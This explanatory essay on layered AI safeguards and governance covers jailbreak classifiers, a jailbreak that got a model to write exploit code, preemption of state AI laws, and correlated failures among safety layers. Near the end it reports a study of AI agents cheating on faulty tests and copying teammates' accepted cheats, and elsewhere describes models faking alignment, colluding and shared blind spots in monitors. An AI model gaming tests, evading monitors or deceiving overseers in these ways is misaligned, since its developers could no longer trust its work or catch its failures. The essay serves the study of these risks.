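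Account monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations, so it can catch some of what classifiers miss. It also lets staff close an account and study how an attack worked. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* explains that the company keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days for this reason, a policy that has carried "real costs" with customers. Monitoring misses people who spread their work over several accounts or companies, and it often catches misuse only after the model has answered. It also fails open, meaning that every conversation continues as before if the monitor stops working, so someone has to check it.

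Tiered access supplies the missing information about who is asking. A biologist or security team can apply to Anthropic's verification programs and, if approved, use a version with fewer restrictions. This layer fails open when an approved researcher turns out to have bad intentions or someone steals an approved researcher's password. It fails closed for everyone without approval, including a freelance security researcher who has a good reason to ask but no institution to vouch for them.

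### Theft and repair

The classifiers, monitoring and access rules all depend on the developer running the model on computers it controls. A thief who copied the model's weights, its trained parameters, could run it without any of these protections and train away its refusals. Weight security keeps a single theft from removing all these layers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists it among the measures that block harmful actions, alongside sandboxing, which confines a model to an isolated part of a computer system. Weight security aims to stop intruders and disloyal employees, but it does not stop an authorized user from misusing the model through the ordinary service. When it fails, it fails open permanently, because nobody can force a thief to return every copy.

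Incident response deals with whatever the other layers miss. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Within three days, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. Access returned on July 1.

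In some respects this was a graceful failure. Friendly researchers found the gap within days, and the developer could repair it because the model was still on servers it controlled. Anthropic also found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, so an attacker would have gained little. The response was much less graceful, because it failed closed for every user for more than two weeks and the new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often than the old one.

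Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak has to be to justify such measures. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much the technique adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, before anyone knew of it, would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner already detects that flaw. A scale like this can help staff choose a proportionate response, but only to the incidents they hear about.

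### What the classifiers added

The best measure of a second layer is the share of attacks it stops after the first has failed. In 2025, Anthropic tested its constitutional classifiers on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. With refusal training alone, 86 percent succeeded, and adding the classifiers reduced that to 4.4 percent. Assuming that every attempt that succeeded with the classifiers would also have succeeded without them, the classifiers stopped about 95 percent of the attempts that got past refusal training. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in that sample, and the computing needed to run the model rose by 23.7 percent.

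People who learn from each failure are harder to defend against than a fixed set of attacks. In a public challenge that February, four participants got through all eight of Anthropic's test levels within a week, one of them using a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. The classifiers had made jailbreaking difficult but not impossible.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) fixes one weakness in the original design. An answer can look innocent in isolation, so the new classifiers read each answer together with the conversation that led to it. The system refuses 0.05 percent of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Some attacks may still have gotten one or two answers, or vaguer ones.

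The new system also uses far less compute. A lightweight classifier screens all the traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more compute. Together with other changes, this cut compute use by a factor of 40 compared with the researchers' baseline version of the new classifier. The previous year's 23.7 percent was measured against a different baseline.

A second stage adds a layer of defense only if it can catch attacks that the first misses. Suppose each of two classifiers independently catches 90 percent of attacks. If both read everything and either can block a conversation, only 1 percent of attacks get through. If the second reads only what the first flags, and both must agree to block a conversation, 19 percent get through. The second arrangement saves computing and reduces false alarms, but an attack that the first classifier misses never reaches the second, so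 the first has to flag generously. In Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, a probe, which is a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes what it flags to a separate AI classifier.

Outside testers have found Fable 5.1's safeguards hard to beat. An automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan tried to extract useful information on 100 harmful and 100 borderline questions, and succeeded on two of the borderline ones. This is encouraging, but Anthropic arranged the test and published the result, and a determined attacker can keep trying for much longer than a contractor does.

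### What layering costs

Much of the protection burdens users with false alarms. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. A cut that large suggests the original setting had blocked a great deal of legitimate science.

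Layers also require staff. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving people from other teams, which delayed the work they had been doing.

Advocates of layering accept that some attacks may succeed. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and it expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak for its own models. It aims to make jailbreaks narrow or resource-intensive and to shut down successful attacks quickly. Layering helps only if the layers differ enough that whatever defeats one doesn't also defeat the next.

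By that standard, Fable's layers are only partly independent. The classifiers are separate systems, so talking the model out of a refusal doesn't switch them off. But the probe that screens cybersecurity traffic reads the model's internal activity, so a prompt that changes how the model interprets a request might mislead the probe too. The same company also decides what counts as dangerous and trains the model, the classifiers and its reviewers accordingly, so a danger it has overlooked could pass through all of them.

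## The case for resilience and dispersed authority

One company runs nearly all of Fable's safeguards, and those safeguards don't protect against a comparable model built by someone else. Supporters of resilience therefore want most of the protection to sit outside AI companies, in hospitals' computer networks, email filters and the firms that make DNA to order, where it works whichever model an attacker uses. Supporters of dispersed authority apply similar reasoning to government. They want several public bodies to be able to act on AI, so that one agency's failure doesn't leave everyone unprotected.

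### One chokepoint

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a widely discussed version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and reject forecasts of a sudden leap to superintelligence. They also oppose nonproliferation policies, among which they include export controls, licenses to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open-weight releases.

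Nuclear nonproliferation has cost a great deal, but governments could at least partly enforce it because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, since the main techniques are public and training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper. In a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. They regard US export controls on chips as a modest measure that doesn't close off access, because people can download open-weight models or pay to use frontier developers' models.

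A government that wanted to maintain control would therefore have to keep adding restrictions, perhaps on open-weight models, then on paid access to closed ones, then on where researchers may work. Kapoor and Narayanan point to examples from the 1990s. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions online. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The federal government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later rolled back those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking. These examples support the worry about overreach, but the government also retreated, so a permanent expansion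 of state power seems less inevitable than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest.

Finally, they argue that a society that relies on keeping AI scarce has less reason to prepare for widespread AI, so it would be unprepared if the barrier failed because someone stole a model or found a much cheaper way to train one. Licensing may also leave fewer developers in the market. Many applications would then run on the same few models and share their flaws, just as computers running Windows were vulnerable to the same worms in the 2000s.

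Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, on managing AI risk, makes a related point using Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. Attention to the broken levee led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, although depleted public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths.

A country could license models and secure its hospitals at the same time, so licensing would lead to neglect of other defenses only if it drew budgets and attention away from them. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the interval before a new capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that governments should concentrate on using it well. On this view,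 licensing that delays the spread of a capability by only six months is still useful if people spend that time strengthening defenses.

### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Thompson had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies may release. Since the term was vague, Kapoor and Narayanan supplied three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

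- It restricts people because of harm that someone anticipates, not harm that has already happened. This counts for more when a less restrictive measure could also deal with the risk.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that a criminal misuses.
- It bypasses the normal process of government through an emergency declaration, an executive order or some other unilateral act.

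They treat these marks as a matter of degree. The more marks an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. A licensing law that Congress debated and passed would have the first two marks but not the third. A president who blocked releases by invoking the Defense Production Act, which gives the executive broad powers over industry, would probably have all three. Voluntary testing before release is fairly low on the scale.

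The first two marks also describe much regulation that few people object to. Drug approval, for example, restricts honest manufacturers before any patient is harmed. The marks help to identify how an intervention restricts liberty, but whether the restriction is justified depends on how well the alternatives work.

### Defenses outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative starts from a limit on what a model can detect. Someone planning a phishing attack (a fraudulent message that tricks people into giving up passwords) might ask a chatbot for a persuasive email. As with penetration testing, an honest user's request looks the same. The attacker's request is dangerous because of the rest of the plan, which the model cannot detect because it exists only in the attacker's own software. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training avoid this problem because they act on the attack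 itself.

Defenders dealt with earlier threats to computers in much the same way. When worms began spreading across the internet, software companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested their products automatically and got better at distributing patches. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan note that fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unexpected inputs to make it fail, have for years been better than humans at finding flaws. Anyone can download fuzzers, yet they became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. The transition was rough, and for a while teenagers could knock major shopping sites offline.

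The comparison with fuzzers is limited because a fuzzer may show that a program crashes, but a skilled person still has to turn the crash into an attack. The Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards in June had the model both find a flaw and write code to exploit it. That reduces the need for skill, which used to protect places that few skilled attackers bothered to target. Kapoor and Narayanan worry about the same places. They want schools, hospitals, power grids, small businesses and government offices to have AI-assisted red-teaming, and they want rewards for reporting flaws to cover more than technology companies' products.

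Their approach to biological weapons is similar. AI may make information easier to get, but an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill that nobody has written down. Companies that synthesize DNA can screen their orders, and authorities can track who obtains dangerous materials. AI can help assess the risk of new compounds. Trusted experts can also try to make something dangerous with AI's help, to find out which checks fail. All of these measures would also be useful against attackers who don't use AI.

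Narayanan and Kapoor think that people with very different expectations about AI could agree on most resilience policies, such as protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, building early warning systems and requiring companies to report incidents. They treat some other measures separately, including open-weight releases, wide access to AI for defense, and competition among regulators, because these would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. Being ready to change course helps less with open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release.

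### Defensive acceleration and adaptation

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed changing which technologies arrive first. His approach, called defensive acceleration or d/acc, is to put money and talent into technologies that make defending easier than attacking, ideally ones that work without a central authority deciding who the attackers are. He compares these technologies to Switzerland's mountains, which made the country hard to conquer and so helped it keep a decentralized government.

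Buterin's examples include cleaner indoor air and early detection of outbreaks, which would help against any pandemic. He also favors software with a mathematical proof of its security, and systems that let people with opposing views agree on corrections to misleading posts. Some technologies are easier to classify as defensive than others. Good ventilation is hard to use in an attack, but a tool that finds software flaws helps whoever runs it first, whether attacker or defender.

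Buterin accepts that d/acc may be too slow if superintelligence arrives within a few years. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested starting with legal liability, with a stronger fallback in which large-scale AI hardware would contain a chip that let it run only if several international bodies authorized it every week. These bodies could withhold their signatures to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Each authorization would apply to every machine, so they could not shut down one company and spare another. Buterin is one of the best-known advocates of decentralization, yet this fallback is a single strong control that fails closed, so his case for dispersing authority evidently depends on having enough time.

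In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Jamie Bernardi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. They look for points between the capability and the harm where people can still intervene. If a thief clones a customer's voice to rob a bank account, for example, the threat of prison may deter the thief (avoidance), the bank can call the customer back before moving any money (defense), and insurance can repay the loss (remedy). Bernardi and colleagues want society to continually assess risks, choose responses and carry them out, and they call the ability to do this resilience. Remedy helps least with the most serious harms, such as deaths, which insurance cannot reverse.

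### Oversight under an unfriendly administration

Asterisk's essay *AI policy must fail gracefully* treats the executive branch as the part of government that most needs a backup. Both the Biden and Trump administrations have made AI policy largely through executive action, which a successor can easily reverse. Trump rescinded Biden's main AI order in his first week. The essay proposes two designs that would preserve some oversight under an administration that did not want it.

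The first concerns whistleblowers. Most existing protections cover people who report a violation of the law, but few laws govern AI. An engineer who discovers a model's dangerous abilities during testing may therefore have no clearly protected way to report them. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill, would protect reports of AI security flaws, of AI-related violations of federal law, and of a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Workers would need only a reasonable belief that the problem existed, so they could report it before it caused harm.

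A worker's retaliation claim would go to the Department of Labor. If the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, the worker could take the case to a federal district court, whereas licensing laws usually treat an agency's silence as approval or refusal. A hostile department could still reject the claim hastily on day 179, as the essay concedes, but it would then have to take an official position that others could examine. The court would decide only whether the employer had retaliated against the worker, so someone else would still have to deal with the dangerous model.

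The other design spreads technical knowledge. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to have its own experts, but cut off the office's funding in 1995. Congress now relies heavily on lobbyists, the executive branch and a small circle of outside specialists. Asterisk's essay proposes reviving the office or building a modern replacement, an idea with support in both parties. A more ambitious version would pay for a network of experts to help state attorneys general, state regulators and courts evaluate AI products. Most attorneys general lack the staff to do this themselves.

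The essay would base that network at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which already employs technologists and works with the states. Events since May have made that choice look risky. On July 1, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal law would override conflicting state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A state attorney general defending such a law might have to ask for help from the agency that had argued against it. The essay does call for legal protection and neutral terms, but experts employed directly by the states would be more independent.

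### Who enforces the state laws

Authority over frontier AI in the United States is already divided. Under California's SB 53, developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives an oversight role to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, while the attorney general can sue violators. Illinois's SB 315 adds private auditors, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

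These bodies have different skills and answer to different people. An emergency office knows how to respond to disasters, a financial regulator is used to supervising complicated companies, and an auditor can examine a developer's records. If California's attorney general loses interest in AI, New York's can still bring cases, though only under New York's law. None of the three states requires a license, so if one of them fails, the remaining safeguards are mostly information and the threat of a fine.

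### The attempt to preempt them

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove one sweeping version, a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws, from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

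Federal pressure may matter even without a court ruling. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, the state replaced the act with a law that mainly requires giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. Colorado had amended the act before, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change.

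Congress can preempt state law more securely than a president can. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that this could displace all three frontier laws. The draft would have put federal safety rules in their place. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it removed so much state law.

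The draft relied on evaluation methods and certified assessors that did not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that if federal preemption takes effect before these are available, state law could disappear with nothing working in its place. A safer law would keep each state rule in force until its federal replacement was operating.

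Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the state laws, but it would leave some enforcement to the states. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and to enforce penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). If a future US attorney general ignored the law, a state could still enforce it, but no state could fill gaps in the federal rules. The bill as introduced also gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

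In November, Trahan proposed changing the bill to "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. If Congress later defunded the federal office that receives incident reports, stricter state systems would still be running. Without the floor, federal law would have replaced those systems and nobody would be receiving reports. Somebody would have to decide which laws count as more protective, though, and the answer may not be obvious if one state demands faster reports and another more detailed ones.

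### If the government is weak

Resilience requires many parts of government to work reasonably well. Congress has to pass laws and provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and someone has to warn hospitals and utilities about new dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this, and write that decades of added procedures and veto points have weakened the American state and that federal action on resilience has been underwhelming. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the bills had reached the House floor. Executive orders are much quicker, which helps explain why presidents keep using them.

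A licensing agency needs a capable state too, including examiners nobody has trained yet. The two approaches also differ in what they achieve when only half finished. A program to secure hospitals that runs out of money halfway through still leaves half the hospitals safer, while a licensing agency with only half its examiners may approve models it has barely tested or delay every model.

This reply works less well for DNA screening. If 19 out of 20 suppliers screen their orders, an attacker can go to the twentieth. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called such cases "weakest-link" problems in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). Screening therefore needs a rule that covers every supplier, probably in several countries, so some of the measures Kapoor and Narayanan recommend still require strong central authority.

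### If everyone waits

Dividing responsibility among many bodies may also lead each to leave the work to the others. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled this in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Suppose *N* organizations use the same flawed software, and any one of them can fix it for everybody at a cost *c*. If nobody does, each loses *b*. When they decide separately and all follow the same strategy, the chance that nobody fixes the flaw is (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)), which rises as *N* grows. If the fix costs a fifth of the potential loss, that chance is 4 percent with two organizations and about 17 percent with ten.

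The model assumes that nobody has the job. A law can remove much of the problem by assigning the job, as California does by designating an office to receive developers' incident reports. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly want the federal government to be a hub that sends information to those who need it. Efforts against child sexual abuse material show that dispersed groups can cooperate. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay on managing AI risk, these efforts combine institutions with different expertise and provide shared infrastructure that lowers everyone's costs. A hub can also fail, but the hospitals and companies it serves would keep any defenses they had already installed.

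### Overlaps and gaps in the patchwork

Industry groups object mainly to the expense of many different rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, and states enacted 131 of them. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions.

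Very few of those 131 laws concern frontier developers, and those developers can often manage the overlap. New York gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and California gives it 15 days, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), so a company that reports to both within 72 hours meets both deadlines. Contradictory requirements would be much harder to handle, but a federal standard could resolve the contradictions without abolishing the other requirements.

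Gaps in coverage matter more for safety. Most states have no frontier AI law, although their residents benefit when a developer publishes a safety framework to comply with California's. A federal minimum standard would cover the other states and leave stricter state laws in place, but Congress may take time to agree on one. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will outlast November's midterm elections, in which Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress.

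Asterisk's essay concedes that dispersed authority can slow good policies as well as bad ones, and that some states will write poor laws. It accepts these drawbacks partly because it assumes there is still time to experiment. States can also copy one another's mistakes. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all rely on the 10^26 compute threshold, so a dangerous model below it could fall outside all three.

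## Do the layers fail together?

A shared compute threshold is only one thing that can make several safeguards fail at once. Supporters of layered defense have to show that such common-cause failures are rare, or that designers can make them rare.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a developer protects a chatbot with four safeguards, and each misses 20 percent of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, so that a miss by one makes a miss by the others no more likely, the chance that a dangerous request gets past all four is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16 percent (one in 625).

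Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model when components may not fail independently. They assume that a share *β* of each component's failures has a common cause, which disables every component at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. If *n* layers each miss a share *q* of threats, the share that gets past all of them is approximately *βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)^*n*.

If β is 10 percent, each safeguard misses 2 percent of requests for a reason that affects all four, and 18 percent for reasons of its own. The shared failures let 2 percent of requests through all four safeguards. Another 0.18^4, or about 0.1 percent, get through because all four happen to fail separately. The total is 2.1 percent, which is 13 times the figure for independent safeguards and no better than a single safeguard that misses 2 percent.

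| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Missed by two layers | Missed by four layers | Missed by eight layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 0.16% | 0.0003% |
| 1% | 4.1% | 0.35% | 0.20% |
| 10% | 5.2% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 11% | 10% | 10% |

With a β of 10 percent, doubling the safeguards from four to eight barely lowers the miss rate. Halving β to 5 percent while keeping four safeguards would cut the miss rate to 1.1 percent.

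*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example. Ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent. If they always failed together, the system would fail 10 percent of the time, and a single technique with a 1 percent failure rate would be ten times safer.

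The beta-factor model is crude. In practice, a common cause often disables two layers and leaves the others working. The model also treats threats as random, whereas the adversary in Delaney's argument would look for the shared flaw and use it every time. The 10 percent here is only an illustration.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Physical parts tend to wear out at different times, so a spare will usually work when the first part breaks. But *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that this reasoning doesn't automatically apply to software, which fails because of design faults that every copy shares.

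Computer scientists proposed a way around this in 1978. Separate teams would each write their own version of the same program, and the system would use the majority output. Some real systems used two programs and treated any disagreement as a warning. On Swedish railways, for example, the signals turned red if the two programs gave different results. The method assumes that people who work separately make different mistakes.

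Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

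Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half the faults appeared in more than one program. For instance, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Using programmers from two universities didn't prevent shared faults, since each one involved programs from both. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places. Testing may also remove the unusual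 errors and leave the common ones.

The same data are more encouraging about how much a second layer helps. An average program failed on about 700 of the million tests. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that an average pair failed together on about 13, compared with fewer than one if their failures had been independent. In beta-factor terms, roughly 2 percent of the failures were shared, so a second program would still have exposed about 98 percent of the first one's failures.

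Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and its designers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately. The designers had also been careful not to overgeneralize the result. The longest program had only 1,004 lines, most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees, and the experiment covered a single problem.

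### Models that make the same mistakes

Writing several versions of a program used to multiply the cost. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made it much cheaper and that people are experimenting with it again. Developers also use one model to check another's work, as Anthropic does with its classifiers. The benefit of both approaches depends on the models making different errors.

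*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent for random choice.

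Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. So using another company's model as the checker may help less as models improve.

Kim and colleagues then used some models to grade others. A grader marked a wrong answer as correct when the grader itself had made the same mistake, so it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company. A monitor could presumably miss harmful behavior in a related model for the same reason.

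*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even closer agreement. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

A single safeguard layer can usually block a request by itself, without a majority vote, so it is more relevant how often every model fails. All 15 models were wrong on 1.6 percent of the legal questions. That is much lower than the best model's error rate of 9.5 percent, but much higher than it would be if the models failed independently. Even if each model had missed half the questions, 15 independent models would all have missed only about one in 33,000. The 1.6 percent may also overstate the benefit of layering, because a model can guess the right answer by luck. And a filter that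 blocked a request whenever any of 15 models objected would probably stop many harmless requests.

Language models' forecasting errors are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Earlier research on other questions found that the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3 among people in a forecasting crowd. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

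None of these tests measured whether models could spot dangerous requests, so we can't use them to estimate β for a real set of safeguards. But they are good evidence against assuming that β is close to zero just because the models have different names.

### Seven alignment techniques

Dung and Mai looked for the same kind of overlap in alignment techniques, which are methods that developers use or propose to make AI systems behave safely. They chose seven techniques and seven conditions under which a technique might fail, then used published research and their own reasoning to judge which conditions could cause each technique to fail.

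- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for the kinds of answers that human raters prefer.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) has another model do the rating, guided by written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalization trains a capable model on the judgments of a less capable supervisor.
- Debate has two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
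- Representation engineering finds patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or suppresses them.
- Iterated amplification has a person divide a hard task among weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined result.
- Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed, is a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

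Dung and Mai's table marks which techniques each condition threatens. Turned around, it gives the techniques that should still work:

| Condition | Techniques that should still work |
|---|---|
| Developers won't accept extra cost or weaker performance | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Representation engineering, iterated amplification |
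| Models start faking good behavior early in training | Debate, Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| AI systems collude with one another | RLHF, representation engineering, iterated amplification |
| Training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave broadly | Representation engineering, Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | Representation engineering, Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
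| Models generalize from alignment training in dangerous ways | Scientist AI |

Their discussion is less favorable to iterated amplification than the table, since it warns that both deception and collusion could affect the method.

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization are the easiest to add to current training, but they share almost all their weaknesses. A developer who used all three would have much less protection than three methods with separate weaknesses would provide. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses, but they would probably cost more or produce less capable systems, so companies in a race have little reason to choose them.

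The most promising pair is debate and representation engineering. At least one of them should work under each condition in the table except the last. But Dung and Mai knew of no developer that had trained a leading model through debate, and they couldn't say whether the two techniques would work together.

The table shows only whether a weakness exists, not how likely each condition is or how often a technique would fail under it, so nobody can calculate β from it. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. They leave out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, which they consider promising additions because these work so differently from the seven techniques.

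Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed the model's behavior only in narrow contexts. Poor generalization matters more than a weakness in one technique would, because six of the seven depend on good behavior carrying over from training to new situations.

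Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sees a similar overlap. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He calls attempts to shape how models generalize "very correlated with one another". None of these attempts would work if very capable models learn to do whatever training rewards, no matter how researchers arrange the details. Methods for monitoring and controlling models could also fail together once people can't recognize malicious behavior even when someone points it out.

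ARC is developing an alternative to the existing methods, so Christiano has some reason to emphasize what they have in common. But he gives ARC only about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and he thinks the existing methods are more likely than not to remain workable in principle.

### When one failure causes the next

The beta-factor model covers causes that make several layers fail at once, but not a failure in one layer that causes another to fail. Failures can spread this way when AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, read and build on one another's work.

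Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that passed the faulty test, which its instructions forbade. The research used 17 experiments and more than 20,000 agents.

Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams whose shared record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it did the same. If two agents each cheated 7 percent of the time independently, both would cheat on about 0.5 percent of problems. If the second always saw the first one's accepted cheat, both would cheat on about 6.6 percent.

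In one experiment, rejecting cheats did not fully stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the shared record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that cheating spreads because an "accepted" label may work as permission and because the record shows other agents a method that passes the test. Rejecting the code removes the permission, but other agents can still see the method.

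Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early enough. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 with one warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 with two warnings. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

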